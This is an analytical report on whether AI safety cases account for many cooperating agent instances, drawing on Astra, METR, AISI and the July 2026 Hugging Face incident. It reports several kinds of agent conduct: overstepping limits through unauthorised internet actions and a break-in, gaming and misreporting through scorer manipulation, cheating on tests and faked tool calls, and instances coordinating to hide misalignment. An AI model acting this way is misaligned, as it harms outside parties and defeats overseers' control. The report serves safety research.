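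The most direct evidence came from tests against a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or directions. In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it broke in within 12 hours.

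A single success is enough to show that a group of agents like this one can do the job, even though OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts. It doesn't show that one agent could have done it, because OpenAI published no comparison without subagents. A reader who takes Critical to mean "a single instance" would therefore need other evidence, unlike one who accepts any arrangement that works without human intervention.

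The automated tests combine attempts in different ways. In ExploitBench, which concerns known flaws in a browser component, Astra made five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI pooled what they achieved, so the model received full credit if any attempt gained full control. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that it remembered some old flaws from training. In SRE-Bench, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems when OpenAI counted the best of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores show what an attacker might achieve by trying repeatedly, but neither test involves agents that help each other.

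Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and some of its attacks exploited previously unknown flaws. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's tests used different targets and probably different budgets, so their better result can't simply be attributed to the subagents. The difference in results leaves some doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as one of the two conditions for Critical requires. The browser and operating-system tests are better evidence for the other condition, a new kind of attack planned from only a general goal.

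OpenAI therefore reported its largest groups of agents in the tests that led it to conclude that Astra had crossed a threshold, but described single agents in the tests that led it to rule one out. The reverse would have been more informative, since ruling out a threshold requires evidence about groups.

### Tests of contact between agents

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would contact other agents without permission. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never took the improper actions OpenAI was looking for.

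In another test, on very hard cyber problems, 43% of a sample of Sol's attempts included speculation about other agents and the possibility of reaching them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of its attempts.

These tests measure one agent's willingness to communicate. OpenAI had written the messages on the board in advance, so no other agent could answer, propose a plan or divide up work. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests also don't cover agents working for the same user in the same copy of Codex, its programming tool. In internal testing, it had noticed such agents communicating. Contact is easiest in this arrangement, and some of it may be useful and intended.

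Testing for rare behaviour takes many more runs than testing for ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, or about 0.06%. At that rate, a company whose agents completed a million similar tasks would expect about 630 such cases. Scaling up from one agent to a deployment works here if the tasks are similar and the agents don't influence each other.

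### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. METR reached this judgement without a reliable estimate of the model's 50% time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some cases it extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answers.

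| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longer tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, both of which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

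The time horizon describes one agent on one task, while "fully automated AI research" concerns everything a developer could run. METR partly addresses this difference by comparing the model with existing ones. If OpenAI had already been running large numbers of similar models without automating its research, a slightly better one would probably not change that. This inference assumes that OpenAI doesn't greatly increase the number of instances or find a much better way to organise them, and METR's summary doesn't give figures for either.

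METR cautions against treating its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of that approval process. It also reports that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment, a kind of coordination that no time-horizon score would reveal.

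The table below compares the developers' evidence and METR's with the thresholds it was meant to address.

| Evidence | Unit of the evidence | Unit of the threshold | Main gap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, survey on Opus 4.6 | One employee and their instances | One researcher's job, number of instances not stated | Respondents may have imagined different arrangements |
| Anthropic, examples for Opus 4.8 | One agent | Work of large research teams | Agents might correct each other |
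| Anthropic, no sustained doubling (Opus 5.5) | Output of many instances and people | Rate of progress | More instances may run later |
| OpenAI, Astra and self-improvement | Apparently one agent | Whole internal deployment | No reported test of a group |
| OpenAI, Astra and cyberattacks | One agent with up to 64 subagents | One instance or a group | No comparison with a single agent |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent, compared with earlier models | One superhuman scientist, or a rate of progress | Assumes similar numbers and organisation |

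### The UK's 32-step attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, becoming the second model to do so. The first, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. In later results that Research & Development World collected, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

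Suppose that 3 in 10 was the true success rate of the April version, and that five agents each attacked a separate copy of the network. If their attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

But ten runs are too few to support a figure as precise as 83%. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (an exact 95% interval). Across that range, the chance of at least one success in five attempts runs from 29% to over 99%.

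The apparent improvement from 3 to 6 successes is uncertain for the same reason. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. These twenty runs don't establish that the newer version is better, though other evidence may well show it. AISI has since released a tool that keeps running a test until the result is precise enough.

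Each of the five agents attempts all 32 steps alone, so the 83% also doesn't measure coordinated work. Real attackers might have one agent look for passwords while another maps the network, or have one check the other's commands. In a simple model where the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, an overall success rate of 30% implies about 96.3% on each step. If a checking agent prevented half of the failures, the rate per step would rise to about 98.2%, and the chance of completing the attack in a single attempt would rise from 30% to about 55%.

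Cooperating agents could also do worse, because agents working in one network can get in each other's way, and one careless agent may alert the defenders, who then shut out the rest. AISI's ten runs show that Mythos Preview can complete this attack, but we can't calculate from them how well five cooperating agents would do.

### Other government tests

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests to detect early signs that models could copy themselves. A score on such tests describes one agent's abilities and doesn't give R, the average number of further copies each copy starts.

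AISI tested Astra's behaviour as well as its ability, and published the results in September 2026. It put the model in simulations of difficult cyber tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 samples (12%), including attempts to get malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 samples.

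Each version was sampled about 500 times, so these rates are much more precise than those from ten runs. The first rate probably lies between 9% and 15%. Even at the lower rate, we would expect four unauthorised attacks in a thousand similar attempts. But other models simulated all the tool results, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. AISI did not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. A developer therefore can't estimate the number of real-world attacks just by multiplying either rate by the number of agents it runs.

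AISI also had an incident, during a cyber evaluation between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to its report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, agents acted on the live internet. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorised action, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help with a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. One attempt may contain several actions, so 19 out of 122 should not be read as a success rate or as the share of attempts that went wrong.

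In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government. It and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. They found that it was behind the leading closed American models. Kimi K3 could rank lower agent for agent and still be more dangerous to a particular target if an attacker could afford to run many more instances of it.

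AISI's summaries of its work up to late October 2026, including the joint assessments, mention no test in which a government ran several agents together on one task. The full reports may describe some, and governments don't publish everything they test. The closest published work is on token limits. AISI and Irregular found that cyber agents succeed more often when testers allow them more tokens, and AISI later reported that raising the usual limits also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. If one agent fails under a low token limit, that is therefore weak evidence even about what the same agent could do with more tokens.

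## Checking how many instances a safety case covers

A safety case draws a conclusion about use from test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie that conclusion to "a given context". The number of instances is part of that context, but even the definition of deployment can leave it out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defines deployment as "releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks", which covers who uses the system and what for, but not how many copies run.

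A reviewer should look for a sentence that specifies how many instances the safety case applies to. If there isn't one, the argument may still account for large numbers of instances indirectly, so the reviewer should check whether it covers coordination between instances, rare failures that repetition makes likely, and the total volume of use.

### From subsystems to the whole deployment

In Clymer and colleagues' method, the number of instances belongs in the opening description of what the developer wants to deploy. In one of their sample descriptions, the developer would "give 1000 beta internet users access to the AI macrosystem through a chat console", which specifies the number of people but not the number of instances. If each person can hold 50 conversations at once, the developer is proposing up to 50,000 concurrent instances.

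The developer must also justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights. If that assumption is wrong, the count of instances no longer holds. The developer then estimates what each subsystem could do without help from the others.

Most of the arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe apply at this stage. They concede that such arguments are generally impractical for a large collection of systems. For instance, it would be hard to train a thousand AI systems to take over a mock AI company together. A safety case that stops at this stage doesn't cover instances that cooperate, even if there are only ten, though it may cover a million that act alone.

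In the last step, the developer looks for harmful plans that are easier for a group of subsystems than for one, then estimates whether a group could carry them out and whether it would. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a biological weapon that no single system could develop but a large collection might, by sharing insights. They suggest measuring how the quality of such research changes as the number of systems rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The systems might hide their ability when they work in larger groups, but reviewing a random sample of their outputs should expose extreme cases.

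The developer has to combine the risk from subsystems acting alone with the risk from interactions. Suppose the limit on the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. There is a 0.06% chance that at least one subsystem causes one alone, and if none does, there is a further 0.06% chance that interactions cause one. Each figure is under the limit, but the total, about 0.12%, is over it.

For rare failures, Clymer and colleagues borrow the engineering principle of fault tolerance, under which no single failure should be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an agent and two monitoring models to fail on the same task, and that each fails on one task in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one task in a billion, so a developer whose agents complete a billion tasks a year should expect one catastrophe a year. If a shared cause, such as a malicious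 prompt, makes all three fail together on one task in a million, the developer should expect 1,000 a year. Increasing use in stages helps a developer notice when independent failures become more common, but correlated failures may come without warning.

### An inability argument from claim to evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models, since OpenAI has placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. But the template sets out every step between a test score and a claim about deployment, so readers can see where the argument moves from the instances tested to the instances deployed.

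| | Claim | Support | What the claim covers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed | A split into conventional attacks and novel ones, with monitoring for the novel ones | Whole deployment |
| 2 | Conventional attacks with the model pose no unacceptable risk | A list of combinations of attacker, method and target, with outside review | Whole deployment |
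| 3 | The model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice against critical infrastructure | Test tasks that predict real skill | One attacker |
| 4 | The model can't reach the apprentice's level on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws | One or more ways of running the tests | The model, in any arrangement this attacker would use |
| 5 | The model scored below that level, and testers brought out its full ability | Scores, transcripts, fine-tuning and independent review | The arrangement tested |

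A technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. Goemans and colleagues define the AI system only as the hypothetical system "that is being assessed", and they never give a number of instances in the template.

Suppose a developer fills in the template with 50 hacking puzzles. Apprentices solve 20 of them on average, and one agent, with one attempt at each, solves 14. Claim 5 appears to hold, but claim 4 doesn't follow, because the data analyst could run five agents on every puzzle. If different agents succeed on different puzzles, they might solve 22 between them. The analyst wouldn't need any skill to pick out the correct answers, because each puzzle contains a hidden string that an agent either finds or doesn't.

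Testers using the template could account for multiple instances when they set the attacker's resources. Goemans and colleagues want tests to reflect the software and computing budget that an attacker would realistically have, so a budget of $1,000 could indirectly limit the number of instances. But the template doesn't require testers to spend that budget on several instances at once. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on teams of AI agents that exploit unknown flaws, though only as a reason for concern about future systems.

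The larger change comes between claim 3 and claim 2, where "the model failed the task" becomes "the deployment cannot do it". To justify this step, the developer repeats the argument for other attackers, methods and targets. This covers more kinds of attacker but doesn't account for how many there are of each kind. If the model raises each attacker's yearly chance of success by 0.1 percentage points and 10,000 people try, we'd expect ten extra successful attacks a year.

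In one example, Goemans and colleagues assume that risks that are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. The full safety case would have to support this assumption for areas of danger such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the template has no similar claim about many attackers using one model.

Their definition of "uplift", or help for attackers, also leaves out volume. A model gives uplift if it makes an attacker as effective as someone in a higher skill tier. An experienced hacker who uses it to run 500 operations at their usual standard therefore gets no uplift. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and leave "larger-scale or more frequent attacks" to further research.

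Starting from the easiest attacks can also miss risks from attackers who can afford more instances. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't enable a basic attack, it probably doesn't enable a more sophisticated one. That is sensible for a fixed number of instances, but the template's better-resourced attackers include states that spend $1 million to $10 million on an operation. Such a state could afford at least a thousand times as many instances as the data analyst, so the model might be valuable to the state even if it is useless to the analyst.

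### The missing premises

To get from the failed test to the claim about deployment, a developer would have to support these premises:

1. No group of instances that the attacker could afford would reach the apprentice's level, even if its members retried tasks or checked each other's work.
2. Attackers with more money couldn't gain a dangerous ability by running larger groups.
3. The expected harm stays acceptable when the developer adds up everyone likely to try and every target they might choose.
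4. Instances that serve different users, or work inside the company, don't combine into a larger group.
5. All of this stays true as prices fall and use grows, or the developer reopens the case when it stops being true.

Each premise needs different evidence. Tests of groups could support premises 1 and 2, while premise 3 requires an estimate of how many people would try. For premise 4, a reviewer would need to know what the instances share, such as memory or a message channel. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a reusable template for systems that change after release. This template could support premise 5 if a developer treats adding instances as a change to the system.

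The same paper has a template for arguing from marginal risk, the risk that a new system adds to what already exists. A developer making this kind of argument can also overlook the number of instances. If a new model is no more capable than its predecessor but costs a tenth as much to run, each attacker can afford ten times as many instances. Comparing one instance of each model would show no added risk.

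If an inability argument relies on the developer capping the number of instances, it is partly an argument about control. Goemans and colleagues define inability as being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards", and such a cap is a safeguard. The argument then needs evidence that users can't get round the cap by opening more accounts, and that nobody can steal the weights. In a pure inability argument, only circumstances outside the developer's control, such as an attacker's budget or supply of chips, can limit the number of instances.

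Clymer and colleagues set an even stricter standard, requiring that the systems be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources. A developer that claims inability in this sense should assume about as many instances as a capable thief of the model could run.

### Inability to scheme

A misuse argument can estimate the number of instances from the attacker's budget. That doesn't work for scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, because the developer pays for the instances. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) calculate the risk as a product of three probabilities: that a system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. The product covers the system's whole lifecycle,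 so in principle it includes every instance that ever runs. But the tests they describe estimate whether "the model" has an ability.

Their worked example is an imaginary agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. A "restricted number of internal employees" use it. The example doesn't specify the number of employees or running copies. In the attack they consider, the agent alters payment details in the data so that a model trained on that data would send a partner company's money to a digital wallet. The wallet's credentials stay in the agent's logs, where future instances might find them. The plan depends on a later instance completing what an earlier one started, even though the instances never exchange messages.

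In the example, single instances of the agent succeed in about half of the simulated attacks, so the developer can't argue that the agent is incapable of harm. If they had failed every time, the developer would still have needed to test groups of instances, for example with one altering the data and another checking whether a reviewer would notice.

Balesni and colleagues also consider a system that pursues only 1 in 10,000 good opportunities to misbehave. If a test presented 1,000 opportunities, there would be about a 90% chance that the system attempted nothing. Over 100,000 opportunities in deployment, we would expect ten attempts, and about five successes if half of them worked. They raise this as a weakness of tests for hidden goals. Misbehaving so rarely doesn't make a model look less capable when testers instruct it to attack, so a developer can avoid the problem if it can show that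 the model is unable to carry out the attack.

In the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues test for two abilities that they believe scheming requires. Stealth is the ability to do something harmful without getting caught, such as making a user miss an important meeting while acting as their assistant. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, which it might use to remove a limit on its output. The researchers found no concerning levels of either in leading models from May 2025. That result is too old to support a safety case for current models, but the form of argument is still useful.

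An argument from missing prerequisites is more reliable for large numbers of instances than one from failed attacks. If no instance knows how to hide what it is doing, a thousand instances probably can't either. The argument is weaker if an instance occasionally has the ability. Suppose each instance has a 2% chance of discovering how to remove its output limit. Among 100 independent instances, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 87%, and if they share a memory, that instance can share the discovery with the rest. Stealth usually doesn't spread this way, because each additional participant could reveal the plan. A group test is therefore more urgent for situational awareness than for stealth.

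The table compares the three documents from 2024.

| Document | Coordination | Repeated rare failures | Volume of use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Clymer and colleagues | A separate step for interacting subsystems | Fault tolerance and staged deployment | Part of the opening description, with no required figure |
| Goemans and colleagues | No claim about it | No claim about it | Left to further research |
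| Balesni and colleagues | Future instances may finish an attack; systems may signal to each other | A system that acts on 1 in 10,000 opportunities | A lifecycle probability, with no number of instances |

### From sketches to risk reports

In 2024, Anthropic also published sketches of components of safety cases for ASL-4, the fourth level of safeguards it was then planning. The sketches relied on examining a model's internal workings, on control measures and on the incentives that training creates, rather than mainly on the model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic has since moved to reporting on models it is running. It published a pilot report in 2025, then a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the broader risk reports that its policy now requires.

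The pilot report's conclusion covered a whole deployment. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged that the risk of sabotage from "internal and external use" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic also applied the conclusion to future models within a specified scope. A reviewer should check whether that scope limits a future model's usage as well as its capabilities, because a successor no more capable than Opus 4.1 could still run as ten times as many instances.

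Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 argues, among other things, that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and only limited "context-dependent misalignment", meaning bad behaviour that appears in some situations. The number of instances affects these two claims differently. A coherent goal would probably be in the weights, so every instance would have it, and instances could work towards it together without agreeing on a plan. Ruling out such a goal therefore removes one important reason for instances to coordinate. Cases of context-dependent misbehaviour become more numerous as the model is used more.

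Anthropic also argues that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined the tests of its alignment, partly because it has limited reliability on complex tasks. This inability argument, which is one part of a larger case, is less reassuring when a model has many chances, especially if its failures are hard to see. Suppose that each attempt to distort a test has a 1% chance of success, and that Anthropic stops everything after the first discovery. By Clymer and colleagues' formula for independent attempts, if each attempt has a 20% chance of discovery, the chance that one succeeds before any is discovered is at most about 5%. If the chance of discovery is only 1%, because most failed attempts look like ordinary mistakes, the limit rises to 50%, even though the model is no more reliable. A reviewer should therefore ask how often Anthropic would notice a failed attempt.

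METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places. Anthropic revised the report after the 11 February version, and METR (2026) reviewed the 3 March version separately. METR recommends reading its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. Citations of a number or an assumption from a risk report should therefore include the version.

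In a broader risk report that also centres on Opus 4.6, Anthropic goes through possible routes to harm one by one, including sabotage of research at other well-resourced AI developers and of decisions in major governments. Sabotage of government decisions depends mostly on access, since a single instance with the right access might mislead an official. Quietly slowing a rival's research could take thousands of instances over many months, so a reviewer should look for a number of instances mainly in the discussion of research sabotage.

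The same report covers models besides the main one, including a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests. The two versions probably share many weaknesses, so it would be a mistake to assess 10,000 instances of one and 10,000 of the other as if they were unrelated. A claim about all of Anthropic's models should include the 20,000 together.

OpenAI addressed training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026 after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A safety case for training needs its own count of instances, because a model in training may have no users and still run many times. Suppose a developer trains a model by having 20,000 instances attempt tasks at once and repeats this 500 times, for a total of 10 million attempts. If one attempt in a million leads to an escape from the test environment, the developer should expect ten escapes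 before deployment. Training also changes the weights, so an escape rate measured early may not hold by the end.

### When a safety margin covers several instances

Developers can reasonably argue that group tests aren't always needed. If one instance fails by a wide margin, or fails despite having far more resources than an attacker could obtain, the result may also cover several instances. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing such a margin by testing easier versions of a dangerous task. If a model can't do those, small improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest conservative thresholds, which leave room for methods that testers don't know about.

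If each of N repeated attempts succeeds with probability at most p, the chance that any succeeds is at most Np, whether or not the attempts are independent. A margin is wide enough if Np is still acceptably small.

Failed test runs alone rarely show that a model would also fail across many attempts. If a model fails all of 3,000 independent runs, its true success rate is probably below about 0.1% (at 95% confidence). Ten similar attempts then have at most about a 1% chance of producing a success. For 1,000 attempts, the upper limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a success to lower that limit to 1%. Developers therefore need evidence about why the model fails as well as how often.

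The reason instances fail matters even more when they divide a task or check each other. In the simple model used above for the UK's 32-step attack, an instance that completes each step 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of finishing a 20-step attack, which looks like a wide margin. If the failures are careless mistakes and checking prevents three quarters of them, the chance rises to about 36%. If instances instead fail because they all lack an essential piece of knowledge and can't look it up, checking doesn't help and the margin is real.

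A reviewer can also ask how quickly performance improves as testers add instances. Suppose one instance scores 20 on a test and the danger threshold is 50. If every tenfold increase in instances adds 5 points, reaching the threshold would take a million instances, and few attackers could afford that many. If every tenfold increase adds 15 points, 100 instances are enough. The margin for one instance is 30 points in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether a group would be dangerous. Tests with 1, 10 and 100 instances would distinguish the two cases, although the trend might not continue beyond the largest group tested.

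Testing one well-resourced instance can sometimes replace testing a group. If an attacker's instances would mostly search through possibilities or retry failed steps, one instance with the same total budget can do much of that work in sequence, so its failure is good evidence that the group would fail too. The evidence is weaker if the attack has a deadline, if the work is too long for one instance to keep track of, or if the model builds on its own mistakes, like the one in the test case of twenty instances for one researcher.

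Testing a large group of instances gives stronger evidence if testers organise the group well. If 100 instances fail with a good division of work and plenty of computing power, 20 instances with the same tools would probably fail too. But a poorly organised group of 100 may do worse than a well-organised group of 20, and an attacker can try many ways of organising a group. The developer should therefore report what the instances shared, how they divided the work and which other arrangements testers tried.

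Falling prices can use up a margin, just as they can bring a model within a cost clause. In the case where each tenfold increase in instances adds 15 points, an attacker who can afford ten instances would score 35. If the price of an instance fell by 90%, the same attacker could afford 100 and would reach the threshold of 50.

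## Comparing the assumption with what ran: the July 2026 incident

A safety margin covers only the arrangement of instances the developer assumed when calculating it. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives outsiders an unusual chance to compare such an assumption with what ran, because two detailed reports on it appeared in August 2026. They are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Both organisations host the second report, but a reviewer should count it once because it describes a single investigation.

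### What OpenAI assumed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet access, and installed software through an internal service that all the agents shared.

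This was nominally a very large number of separate runs with one agent each. If that had been true, each result would have described one instance, and a reviewer could have estimated their combined risk with the repeated-attempts formula.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

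### What ran

From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. On 8 July, some of them discovered they could leave messages for each other in the shared software service. Agents started at least two message boards that day, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got in by combining flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login credentials that other people had left exposed online, then copied four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

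The 1,200 is a total for about five days, during which some agents finished and others started, so it isn't the number running at once. OpenAI withheld some details of how many agents it launched and how large their budgets were. If it launched 20,000, about 6% used the board, and if it launched more, the share was smaller.

The two reports differ somewhat on motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, while OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the investigators didn't check these labels carefully.

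Hundreds of agents with different tasks had a reason to work together, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them, while a solution to one task would help only the agents with that task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the effort was unnecessary. Agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject flags they had obtained improperly.

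The investigation has other limits. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out earlier message boards in training and later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 agent records, most very long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They couldn't rule out that Sol had misled them.

Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the records contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs, so a reviewer who relies on a developer's logs should ask whether the agents could have changed them.

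### Could one agent have done it?

OpenAI attributes the main chain of intrusions to "an instance" of its research model, which suggests that one agent might have been enough. The account by Wijk and colleagues looks more like work passed among three agents. The agent that founded the main board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and a second agent found some. The second agent later discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. About 11 hours after that, a third agent became able to run commands on them.

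Both accounts could be right if one instance carried out most of the steps using material from the board. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and their own report doesn't settle the question.

They do argue that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In the best example, some agents left behind small programs that reported to the board when the scorer started, which happened only after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. A lone agent can't learn anything this way, however capable it is, because it is no longer running when the report arrives. But the milestones on their list come from the effort to fool the test, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not obviously require experiments of this kind. They also acknowledge that the difficulty of the milestones is hard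 to judge without more experiments.

Some evidence suggests that individual agents were very capable. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. This shows that one step didn't require a group, but not that a single agent could have completed every step.

The number of agents and the contact between them can also have separate effects. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out each step, independently of the others. If the agents share their results, each step needs only one agent to work it out.

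| Arrangement | Chance that the break-in succeeds |
| :- | :- |
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 agents with no contact | About 0.1% |
| 1,000 agents that share every result | Over 99.9% |

In this case, contact between agents makes nearly all the difference. But if each agent had a 50% chance at each step, a single agent would succeed about one time in eight, and at least one of 1,000 agents would almost certainly succeed without contact. We would need to know which case the real attack resembled to decide what made it possible.

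The most direct evidence would come from repeating the test in a sealed copy of the systems involved. Testers could give the same total budget to one agent, to many isolated agents, and to the same number of agents with a message board, then compare the results. Neither report describes such a comparison. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in for it, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents. OpenAI later created an evaluation that compared different instructions, not different numbers of agents. It showed that agents were far less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions OpenAI uses in its products.

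An easier method would be to list what the agent had read on the board before each step of the attack. If a step required a credential or tool from another agent, then contact between agents contributed to it. The data for such a list probably exists, because Wijk and colleagues could trace well over 95% of the board's activity to particular agents, but they published only parts of this history.

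The end of the attack also doesn't settle whether the attack depended on coordination. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The loss of coordination could explain the drop, but so could the smaller number of agents. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

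On the published evidence, contact between agents very probably made the attack faster and wider. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after one of them posted a working method on the board. It is still unclear whether a single agent could have broken in with enough time.

### The assumptions that failed

| Assumption | What happened | What a document written per instance would have missed |
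| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents are isolated | They reached each other and the internet through the shared software service | How many agents could meet through one service |
| Attempts are independent | Agents passed on credentials, tools and results | One agent's discovery can raise every other agent's chance of success |
| One agent works on each task | Agents with the same task formed teams, and hundreds with different tasks joined common projects | A score may reflect the work of a group |
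| Each agent pursues its own task | Some agents risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others | Experiments that make sense only for a group |
| Each run starts afresh | An agent passed its notes to a successor, and on 19 July agents running another model used access keys left by earlier ones | Runs at different times can add up |

Tests of single agents could have revealed some of this. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack took part in it. A tester could have measured how likely an agent was to join by showing a single agent a board that already contained plans for an attack, much as OpenAI later did with Astra.

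Such a test would not show how often an agent starts a board. If 20,000 agents started two boards, the rate was about one in 10,000, and 100 tests of single agents would have had about a 1% chance of catching an agent starting one. The test also wouldn't show how agents organise themselves once they meet. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents passed work on. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments back to that one agent in 9 of 30 randomly chosen records.

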